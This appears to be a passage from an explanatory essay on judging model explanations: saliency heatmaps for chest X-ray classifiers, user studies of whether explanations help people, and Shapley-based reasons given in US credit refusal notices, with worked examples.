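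The result also depends on how researchers record what the expert does. In *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods*, Bigolin Lanfredi, Arora and colleagues (2021) tracked the eyes of five radiologists instead of asking them to draw outlines. On one measure, GradCAM matched a radiologist's gaze about as well as another radiologist's gaze did. But radiologists also look at healthy tissue to rule out disease, so a record of where they look doesn't show which areas they based their diagnosis on.

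### Heatmaps of wrong predictions

Saporta and colleagues scored localisation only where the network had correctly detected the finding. Zain, Mahamud and colleagues (2026), in *Do deep chest X-ray classifiers explain where they look?*, also examined incorrect predictions. They produced 1,528 Integrated Gradients maps for three networks on VinDr-CXR, a Vietnamese collection of X-rays on which radiologists had drawn boxes around abnormalities. Even for correct predictions, at most 15.3% of the score fell inside the boxes. When a network predicted the wrong disease, its map was still more concentrated on real abnormalities than expected by chance.

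Such a map may be faithful. A network can detect a real abnormality but misclassify it, and an accurate heatmap will then highlight the abnormality. The error is in how the network classified that region, which a heatmap doesn't show. Maps could also look plausible when a network missed a finding. In 51.4% of one network's misses, the map gave weight to the finding that the network had failed to report.

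Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested whether a plausible map makes a correct prediction more likely. They trained two networks on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and evaluated 303,768 decisions by each, there and at hospitals in Stanford and Hanoi. Between 47% and 66% of the findings that the networks reported were false. For every map they calculated

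$$E=\frac{\text{share of the total score that falls on the chest}}{\text{share of the image that the chest occupies}}.$$

If the chest fills 60% of the picture and receives 90% of the score, $E$ is 1.5. For DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, the median $E$ was between 1.55 and 1.67 for both correct and false findings.

The table shows how well $E$ and the network's own confidence separated correct findings from false ones for DenseNet-121. Each figure is an AUROC, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The last column shows the change when the researchers added $E$ to an error detector built from confidence at the NIH.

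| Hospital | $E$ alone | Confidence alone | Change from adding $E$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.484 | 0.646 | +0.002 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 | −0.009 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 | −0.023 |

In Hanoi, adding $E$ made the detector worse, even though $E$ carried some information. At the NIH, findings whose maps concentrated on the chest were wrong slightly more often, so the detector learned to treat concentration as a sign of error. In Hanoi, such findings were wrong less often. Chapagai and colleagues attribute much of this reversal to differences in which findings the network reported at each hospital. For the other network, a transformer, adding $E$ made almost no difference anywhere.

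The maps did depend on the networks, since randomising the weights changed them completely. The link is especially close in DenseNet-121, where GradCAM computes a map whose sum over the whole image is proportional to the output score, apart from a constant, and then keeps only the positive values. A confident false alarm therefore comes with strong evidence somewhere in the image, usually in the chest, as with a real disease.

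$E$ is a crude measure of plausibility, because a map over the wrong lung scores as well as a map over the lesion. A finer measure might separate correct from false findings better, but it would have to compare the map with the true location of the disease, which is unknown when the network reads a new patient's X-ray. A radiologist could supply her own judgement of the location, but no radiologists read the maps in this study.

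### Experts' outlines as the answer key

Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, argue that human annotations cannot be the standard for judging attribution scores, because a network need not decide as people do. They trained a language model to answer multiple-choice questions about a passage, and it was right 65.7% of the time. When they deleted the questions, the model gave the same answer in 64.0% of cases, usually with little loss of confidence. Anyone asked to mark the important words would mark the question, but a faithful map of this model might give the question a low score.

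The experiment shows that the model could often reach its answer in a way no person would, which is enough for the argument. It does not prove that the model ignored the questions when it had them, because deleting one input changes nothing if another is enough for the answer. In Jack's hospital, for example, either high heart rate or high blood protein could set off the alarm. A mismatch between a heatmap and an annotation may come from the model or the heatmap, and the comparison cannot show which.

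A match between a heatmap and human annotations is better evidence, though still weak. Ju and colleagues concede that most attribution methods don't use the annotations, so a close match probably comes from the model. But some annotations are easy to match. In Chapagai and colleagues' study, DenseNet-121's heatmaps hit an enlarged heart 96% of the time in X-rays from the NIH, and thickened lung lining 5% of the time in X-rays from Hanoi. An enlarged heart fills much of the middle of the image, so a heatmap that always peaked there would do well on hearts even if it didn't depend on the network.

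Expert outlines are a suitable criterion for testing the claim that a map locates disease, just as clinical evidence was in the brain-MRI comparison of metrics. To learn whether the network relies on the lung or the drain, researchers have to erase the drain and rerun the network, or train a network on a planted shortcut.

### Judging whether a label is right

A heatmap that describes the network poorly might still help people. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, showed 320 people photographs with a network's label and its confidence, and asked whether the label was correct. Some participants also saw a heatmap from GradCAM or from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the pixels that best preserve the prediction. Others saw either a heatmap from a program that finds the most conspicuous object without using the network, or three similar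 training photographs with the same label. The network had labelled a third of the test images correctly and made ordinary mistakes on another third. The researchers had altered the remaining third to fool the network.

| Shown besides label and confidence | Accuracy, varied objects | Accuracy, dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| GradCAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
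| Heatmap that ignores the network | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar photographs | 76.1% | 57.2% |

The standard deviation of participants' accuracy was 6 to 11 points. GradCAM's effect on varied objects was a negligible 0.02 standard deviations, and the effect of the similar photographs was about 0.5. Extremal Perturbation lowered accuracy on dogs by nearly as much. Among 11 machine learning researchers, those who saw similar photographs also did better than those who saw GradCAM maps (77% against 68%), but each group had only five or six people.

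Heatmaps look better when the researchers leave out the altered images and weight the rest to match their usual frequency. On varied objects, the network alone was then right about 81% of the time, compared with 85% for people who saw its confidence and up to 89% for people who saw heatmaps. But the program that ignores the network produced gains in the same range, so the benefit may have come from drawing attention to the object.

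Nguyen and colleagues also checked whether standard scores for heatmaps predict how well people do. All three scores they chose are higher when the heatmap falls inside a box that a person has drawn around the object. The correlations with people's accuracy were 0.15 to 0.22 for GradCAM on varied objects and −0.12 to 0.07 in the other cases, so a score explained at most about 5% of the variance. The calculation used only correctly labelled images, on which the right response was always to accept the label, so it provides little evidence about whether a well-placed heatmap helps people notice mistakes.

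### Learning to predict a classifier

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) asked 1,150 people recruited online to predict a classifier's decisions, whether or not they were correct. Participants saw five images with the classifier's decisions, with or without heatmaps, then predicted its decisions on seven new images without heatmaps. They did this three times. Utility is the accuracy of people who trained with heatmaps divided by the accuracy of people who trained without them, so a value of 1 means no benefit.

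How much the heatmaps helped depended on the task. One classifier told huskies from wolves mainly by the background. People who had trained without heatmaps correctly predicted its decisions 56% to 66% of the time, while those who had seen GradCAM maps reached 78% to 86%, which gave GradCAM a utility of 1.34. The best methods had a utility of 1.13 on two families of leaves that lay people cannot easily tell apart. No method helped on red foxes and kit foxes, which the network often confused. The type of heatmap people saw, if any, explained 8.9% of the variance in their accuracy for the huskies and wolves and 4.2% for the leaves.

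Colin and colleagues suggest that a heatmap shows which part of an image a classifier uses, but not what it detects there. People can predict its decisions about huskies just from knowing that it uses the snow, but knowing that it uses a fox's ears helps them little if the two species' ears look alike. Consistent with this, heatmaps were less useful when the highlighted regions looked similar in both classes.

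Colin and colleagues measured faithfulness with a removal test and found that it did not predict how useful a method was. Some of the highest-scoring methods were among the least useful. Because removal tests have faults, this result may reflect the metric more than faithfulness itself. The study also compared only six methods per task.

### Looking for an unknown fault

Finding a fault that nobody has described is harder than learning a classifier's habits from examples. Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people how strongly they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half of the participants had trained a model before. Some of the classifiers relied on a planted shortcut, and only one group knew that this was possible.

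Participants without this warning gave the faulty classifiers a median rating of 4 if they saw no explanations and 3 if they saw SmoothGrad heatmaps. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps were ineffective because a 3 is not a rejection. That is a fair standard for a safety check, but the heatmaps may have had some effect, since sound classifiers got a median of 4 with or without them. Even with the warning, SmoothGrad users gave the faulty classifiers a 3. Only participants with TCAV, which tests whether a model depends on a concept named in advance, rated them as low as 2.

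The heatmaps may still have contained signs of the shortcut that people could not see, as some did in Cardozo and colleagues' experiment.

### Fraud analysts at work

Most of these participants were amateurs, and their tasks were not part of any real job. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) tested three professional analysts who review online purchases for fraud. Adding explanations from SHAP, LIME or TreeInterpreter (a method for tree-based models) to the model's risk score made the analysts' decisions more accurate than the score alone did. The analysts were most accurate, but also slowest, when they saw neither the score nor an explanation.

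*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment with the same analysts and new purchases. The earlier study had raised the share of fraud to 50%, but the new one kept the real rate of 15%. It also let analysts pass doubtful cases to a senior colleague, as they do at work, and used 500 purchases for each condition. One extra condition showed random explanations, and another showed irrelevant ones.

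The largest change was in the measure of success. Accuracy counts every error equally, but a shop cares about money. If $v_i$ is the value of purchase $i$, the share of possible revenue lost to errors is

$$\text{PDR}=\frac{\sum_{\text{wrongly blocked}}(\beta+\delta\lambda)\,v_i+\sum_{\text{wrongly approved}}\alpha\, v_i}{\sum_{\text{legitimate}}(1+\lambda)\,v_i}.$$

Here $\beta$ is the chance that a blocked customer abandons the purchase, $\delta$ the chance that the shop loses the customer's future business, $\lambda$ the value of that business relative to the purchase, and $\alpha$ the cost of fraud per dollar. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.5, $\alpha$ is 1 and we ignore future business. An analyst who wrongly blocks ten \$20 purchases costs the shop \$100, while one who approves a single fraudulent \$2,000 purchase costs it \$2,000 despite having better accuracy.

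By this measure, Amarasinghe and colleagues found no evidence that explanations improved decisions. Their study, published at the AAAI conference in 2024, is a strong test of these tools in this job because it used real analysts, real purchases and the shop's own goal. It is weaker evidence about other jobs. Three people cannot represent all analysts, and they saw mostly purchases about which the model was uncertain, so its explanations may have been little help. Amarasinghe and colleagues also discuss a study in which five anaesthetists predicted low blood oxygen better with a model's score and SHAP values than without either. No one in that study saw the score alone, so the score may explain the whole improvement.

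### Usefulness as the criterion

Colin and colleagues think researchers should judge explanations by whether they help people understand a model, since that is what explanations are for. Amarasinghe and colleagues think researchers should judge them only by whether they improve decisions. They argue that hardly anyone's job is to predict a model's output, and they cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which success at such prediction did not carry over to a real decision.

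An explanation can improve decisions without describing the model. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time, and doctors accept a roughly random 80% of its answers and reverse the rest. They will be right in $0.8\times0.9+0.2\times0.1=74\%$ of cases. If an attractive but meaningless heatmap leads them to accept 95%, they will be right in 86% of cases. At a new hospital where the model is right only 40% of the time, the same heatmap would lower their accuracy from 44% to 41%. Nguyen and colleagues found that people with explanations tended to accept the network's labels more often, except when the heatmap came from the program that ignored the network. Chapagai and colleagues cite a randomised study in which explanations did not protect clinicians from a systematically biased model.

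Usefulness is therefore the right criterion for deciding whether to show doctors a heatmap, provided the trial resembles the setting where they will use it. The trial's result cannot establish whether the heatmap is faithful. Even an accurate map may bring no benefit if people fail to understand it.

Experimenters can narrow the gap by including explanations that carry no information about the model. If these help people as much as the real explanations do, the benefit does not come from information about the model. In Nguyen and colleagues' main comparison, people judged labels no better with GradCAM than with such a heatmap. In Colin and colleagues' husky experiment, people who trained with a heatmap that ignored the classifier correctly predicted its decisions only 53% to 61% of the time, far below the GradCAM group. The GradCAM maps in that experiment must therefore have given people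 some accurate information about the classifier.

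## Reasons given for refusing credit

In the United States, an applicant who is refused credit has a legal right to know the principal reasons. If a model made the decision, the lender may take those reasons from feature-importance scores. Messick's view that validity belongs to an interpretation of a score matters in practice here because the same score can support one statement in a refusal letter but not another.

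### What a lender must tell the applicant

Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1976 to require letters, known as adverse action notices, that give the reasons for refusing credit. Regulation B implements the Act, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) officially interprets its rules on notices in *Comment for 1002.9*. The stated reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender may not leave out a principal reason, even one whose link to creditworthiness is unclear to the applicant, such as the age of a car. But it need not explain how or why a factor counted, so it can write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. The CFPB considers listing more than four reasons unlikely to help the applicant.

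For decisions based on a credit score, the interpretation gives two examples of how a lender can choose the reasons. The lender can find the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of people at or just above the pass mark, or furthest below the average of all applicants. Any method that produces results substantially similar to either is also acceptable. Both examples suit a traditional scorecard, which awards points for each factor and adds them up. In a model with interactions, a factor has no points of its own, so somebody must decide how to divide the joint effects among the factors.

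In circulars issued in 2022 and 2023, the CFPB confirmed that the duty applies fully to complex algorithms. In the first, it also reminded lenders to validate the accuracy of explanation methods that approximate a model, as Blattner and Spiess (2023) note in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*. The CFPB withdrew both circulars in 2025, but Shanklin and colleagues point out that the Act and the official interpretation remain in effect. A final rule issued in April 2026 also did not change the notice requirements. According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, the rule took effect on 21 July and abolished the "effects test", under which a neutral practice could break the law by harming a protected group. A lawsuit seeks to overturn the rule, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* by NCLC, a consumer law centre.

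### The Wells Fargo procedure

Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a way to produce the reasons, and the company later applied for a patent on it. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*. It has four steps:

1. Group features that measure much the same thing, such as several counts of late payments, into one factor.
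2. Choose an approved applicant, real or constructed, as the reference.
3. Divide the gap between the two applicants' scores among the factors with baseline Shapley values, which are interventional SHAP values with a single reference as the baseline.
4. Report the factors with the largest shares.

Nair and colleagues demonstrated the procedure on simulated credit card customers. For one refused applicant, three of the four largest shares before grouping were measures of overdue debt, at 31%, 29% and 17% of the gap, and the other was length of credit history, at 27%. A notice with four reasons would have repeated itself. After grouping, overdue debt accounted for 76% and credit history for 30%. (The total exceeds 100% because other factors had negative shares.)

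Maya, an invented applicant, shows how the reference affects the result. Her lender's model, also invented, calculates a risk score

$$r = u + m + \tfrac12\,um - h,$$

where $u$ is the share of her card limit in use, in tenths, $m$ is the number of late payments in the past year, and $h$ is the length of her credit history in years. The lender refuses anyone who scores above 0. Maya uses 60% of her limit, has made two late payments and has a four-year history, so she scores $6+2+6-4=10$.

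Suppose the reference is a barely approved applicant who scores 0, with 50% of the limit used, no late payments and a five-year history. The difference in history adds 1 point to Maya's score, whatever order the features are changed in. Her late payments add 7 points if card use is still at the reference's level and 8 if it is already at hers, so their share is the average, 7.5. Card use adds 1 point if it is changed before the late payments and 2 if it is changed after them, so its share is 1.5. The table also gives the shares when the reference is a more typical applicant, who scores −9.

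| Factor | Maya | Barely approved applicant | Share of the 10-point gap | Typical applicant | Share of the 19-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit history | 4 years | 5 years | 1 (10%) | 12 years | 8 (42%) |
| Card use | 60% | 50% | 1.5 (15%) | 30% | 4.5 (24%) |
| Late payments | 2 | 0 | 7.5 (75%) | 0 | 6.5 (34%) |

A lender that gives two reasons would cite late payments and card use with the first reference, but credit history and late payments with the second. Both sets of shares are correct. The two references resemble the groups in the CFPB's two example methods.

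### Choosing the reference

Nair and colleagues allow any approved reference. In their demonstration, they set each feature at its 75th percentile, which gave a reference with a 1.6% probability of default. The lender's limit was 25%, and one refused applicant had a probability of 29.4%. The procedure divides the difference in log odds between her and the reference among the features. That difference is 3.24, but only 0.22 of it lies between her and the limit. The shares therefore mostly explain why she is riskier than a very safe customer, not why she was refused.

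Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference close to the approval boundary. In the notice, the lender has to explain why it refused the application instead of approving it, and the CFPB's first example method uses applicants who only just passed. Notices are also meant to educate applicants, and they do this better when they show where an applicant fell short of the standard for approval. This is a good argument, but the law does not require such a reference, since the CFPB's second method uses the average of all applicants.

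The main reason given for a refusal can depend on which people near the approval boundary the applicant is compared with. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, simulated an applicant who had a recent serious delinquency and was using 53% of her available revolving credit. (Sudjianto also worked on the Wells Fargo procedure.) When she was compared with a broad sample of people who had narrowly passed, her main reason was the delinquency. It changed to revolving credit, with the same model and the same record, when the comparison was limited to people in that sample whose payment histories were more like hers. They used 27% of their credit on average.

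### Dividing joint effects

To examine the procedure's other choices, Shanklin and colleagues worked out which test of faithfulness would always prefer the notice that it selects. Let $N$ be the $k$ factors that a notice names, and $D$ a group of factors that the tester resets to the reference's values. The test correlates the fall in the risk score $s$ with the fraction of the named factors that the tester has reset:

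$$\text{Corr}_{D}\left(s(x)-s(x^{\setminus D}),\ \frac{|N\cap D|}{k}\right)$$

Here $x^{\setminus D}$ is the application after the reset, and the groups have weights derived from Shapley's rule. With three factors, the six possible groups (leaving out the empty group and the full one) have equal weight. For Maya and the barely approved reference, a notice that names only late payments gets a correlation of 0.98, compared with −0.20 for one that names only card use and −0.29 for one that names only credit history. The shares rank the factors in the same order, but this agreement is not evidence for the procedure, because Shanklin and colleagues derived the test from it. The test does make the procedure's assumptions visible, including its rule for dividing joint effects.

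In one example, a short credit history and high card use together add 4 to an applicant's log odds of default, but neither adds anything alone. Delinquency adds 3 and credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley rule splits that 4 equally, giving the first two factors 2 each, so a notice that lists two reasons names delinquency and inquiries. Yet correcting either the history or the card use would remove the full 4. If the credit bureau had recorded the card use wrongly, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

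Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone would solve this problem, but when either of two bad factors is enough for the penalty, as with the alarm in Jack's hospital, both would score zero. Shanklin and colleagues therefore leave the treatment of joint effects open. The law requires lenders to give the principal reasons but does not define "principal" for factors that act together. Dividing the effect between the factors avoids counting it twice, but naming a factor whose correction would remove the whole effect may better help people find errors.

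### Three claims a lender could make

A lender that lists "late payments" could mean at least three things, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Result for Maya |
|---|---|---|
| The model scored this factor | The output varies with the factor for at least some applicants | True of all three factors |
| This factor accounts for the largest share of the gap | Exact shares, with a stated reference, grouping and rule for joint effects | Late payments or credit history, depending on the reference |
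| Changing this factor would lead to approval | The model's output at a value the applicant could reach | True of card use, if she can cut it to 10% |

Baseline Shapley values can prove the first claim, because a nonzero share means the model uses the factor. But the official interpretation also requires the lender to disclose the principal reasons, and a factor can affect the score without being one of them.

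The shares are valid evidence for the second claim as long as the lender specifies the comparison, but not for the third, for the same reason that completeness does not let a user infer recourse. If Maya's card use were 10%, her score would be $1+2+1-4=0$ and the lender would approve her. Clearing her late payments would leave her at 2, still above the limit, and if she changed only the length of her credit history, she would need ten more years to be approved. Yet card use has the smallest share when the reference is the typical applicant, so a notice that lists only two reasons would omit it.

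Applicants might also read a reason as a statement about what makes people default. Sudjianto and Burakov come closer to measuring this by calculating how much a factor changes the odds of default once the lender knows the rest of the record. If 10% of applicants with otherwise identical records default, and learning one applicant's card use raises her probability to 20%, her odds rise by a factor of 2.25. But if a record contains two copies of the same delinquency, neither adds anything once the lender knows the other, as with Jack's heart rate and protein, even though a model may score both. Sudjianto and Burakov therefore say that their measure is not an adverse action reason. It also doesn't establish causation, so it can't show that paying off a card would make somebody less likely to default.

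### Tests of commercial tools

Blattner and Spiess worked with FinRegLab, a nonprofit research centre, to test tools that companies sell to lenders, along with free versions of SHAP and LIME. The project's funders included JPMorgan Chase. The researchers used real credit bureau data and treated anyone with a predicted default probability above 10% as refused a credit card. They then used each tool to identify four features behind each of 3,000 refusals.

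One test checked whether the model would approve the applicant most similar to the refused person on the four named features. The other changed those four features, mostly for the better, and reran the model. The table gives average results for boosted trees and a neural network, both with hundreds of features.

| How the tool chose four features | Look-alikes approved | Refused applicants approved after the alterations |
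|---|---|---|
| Largest positive SHAP values (four tools) | 4% | 13% |
| LIME (three tools) | 28% | 3% |
| At random | 33% | 2% |

Two more tools ranked features by absolute SHAP values, and the model approved roughly a fifth of their look-alikes. This weaker result is expected, because a feature with a large negative value counted in the applicant's favour and cannot be a reason for refusal. In the alteration test on a simple logistic regression, LIME moved 16% of applicants to approval, compared with 9% for the tools using positive SHAP values. Blattner and Spiess suggest that LIME did better because its linear approximation suits such a model.

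People who match on four features tend to match on correlated ones too, so the model may refuse the look-alike because of features that the tool did not name. This weakens the look-alike test as evidence about the model. The alteration test avoids this problem. In that test, the features named by positive SHAP values also outperformed four features closely correlated with them, so positive SHAP values do identify features on which the model depends. But altering even the best tool's four features moved only 15% of applicants to approval, partly because many applicants were far above the limit.

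The tools also disagreed about the reasons. Even when two tools both used positive SHAP values and were applied to the same complex model, they shared an average of only 1.8 of their four features for each applicant. Counting features of the same general type as matches raised the average to 2.25. Grouping features can thus make notices more consistent, though part of the gain comes from having fewer categories.

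Blattner and Spiess also asked companies to find changes that would get each applicant approved within a year. For the boosted trees, the companies proposed an average of 62 changes per person, which led to approval for 36% of applicants. One tool reached 98%, but with 235 changes per person. The proposed changes typically shared only one feature with the four reasons the same company had given, and for more than a third of applicants they shared none. Some of the other features may have been closely related to those reasons, but the researchers did not check. Still, the result suggests that the reasons given for a refusal are often a poor guide to what an applicant should change.

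The data provider had hidden the features' exact names, so nobody could translate them into the broader reasons that appear in real notices. The tests therefore cover only the first stage of producing a notice, and applicants might find the finished reasons either clearer or less accurate.

### The lenders' case

Lenders can reply that the law requires them to give reasons, not a plan for getting approved. Nair and colleagues considered using the nearest point at which the model would approve the applicant as the reference, which would show her the smallest change needed for approval. They worried that the approval boundary is an estimate, and that a bank would struggle to explain to many customers why each had a different reference. Their method is also practical because it needs only $2^K$ runs of the model for $K$ factors, or about a million for 20, and it works when the two applicants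 are too far apart for LIME's local approximation.

Broad reasons also have advantages. Blattner and Spiess report that lenders use standard phrases partly because applicants understand them better than the names of model features, and partly to reduce legal uncertainty and protect commercially sensitive details. Lenders that use conventional models also lose detail by grouping features, although compressing a machine learning model's hundreds of features into four reasons probably loses more.

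Nair and colleagues add that lenders should constrain their models so that, for example, more late payments never lower the predicted risk. Such constraints make the shares safer to use as advice. If a factor in such a model has a positive share, moving it towards the reference's value can't raise the risk, although the change may not lower it enough for approval.

These are good reasons to let lenders use the procedure for the claim about shares, but they do not justify leaving applicants to guess which comparison the lender made. Maya's lender could tell her in one sentence that it compared her with people who had only just passed, and that the listed factors are not necessarily the ones to change first.
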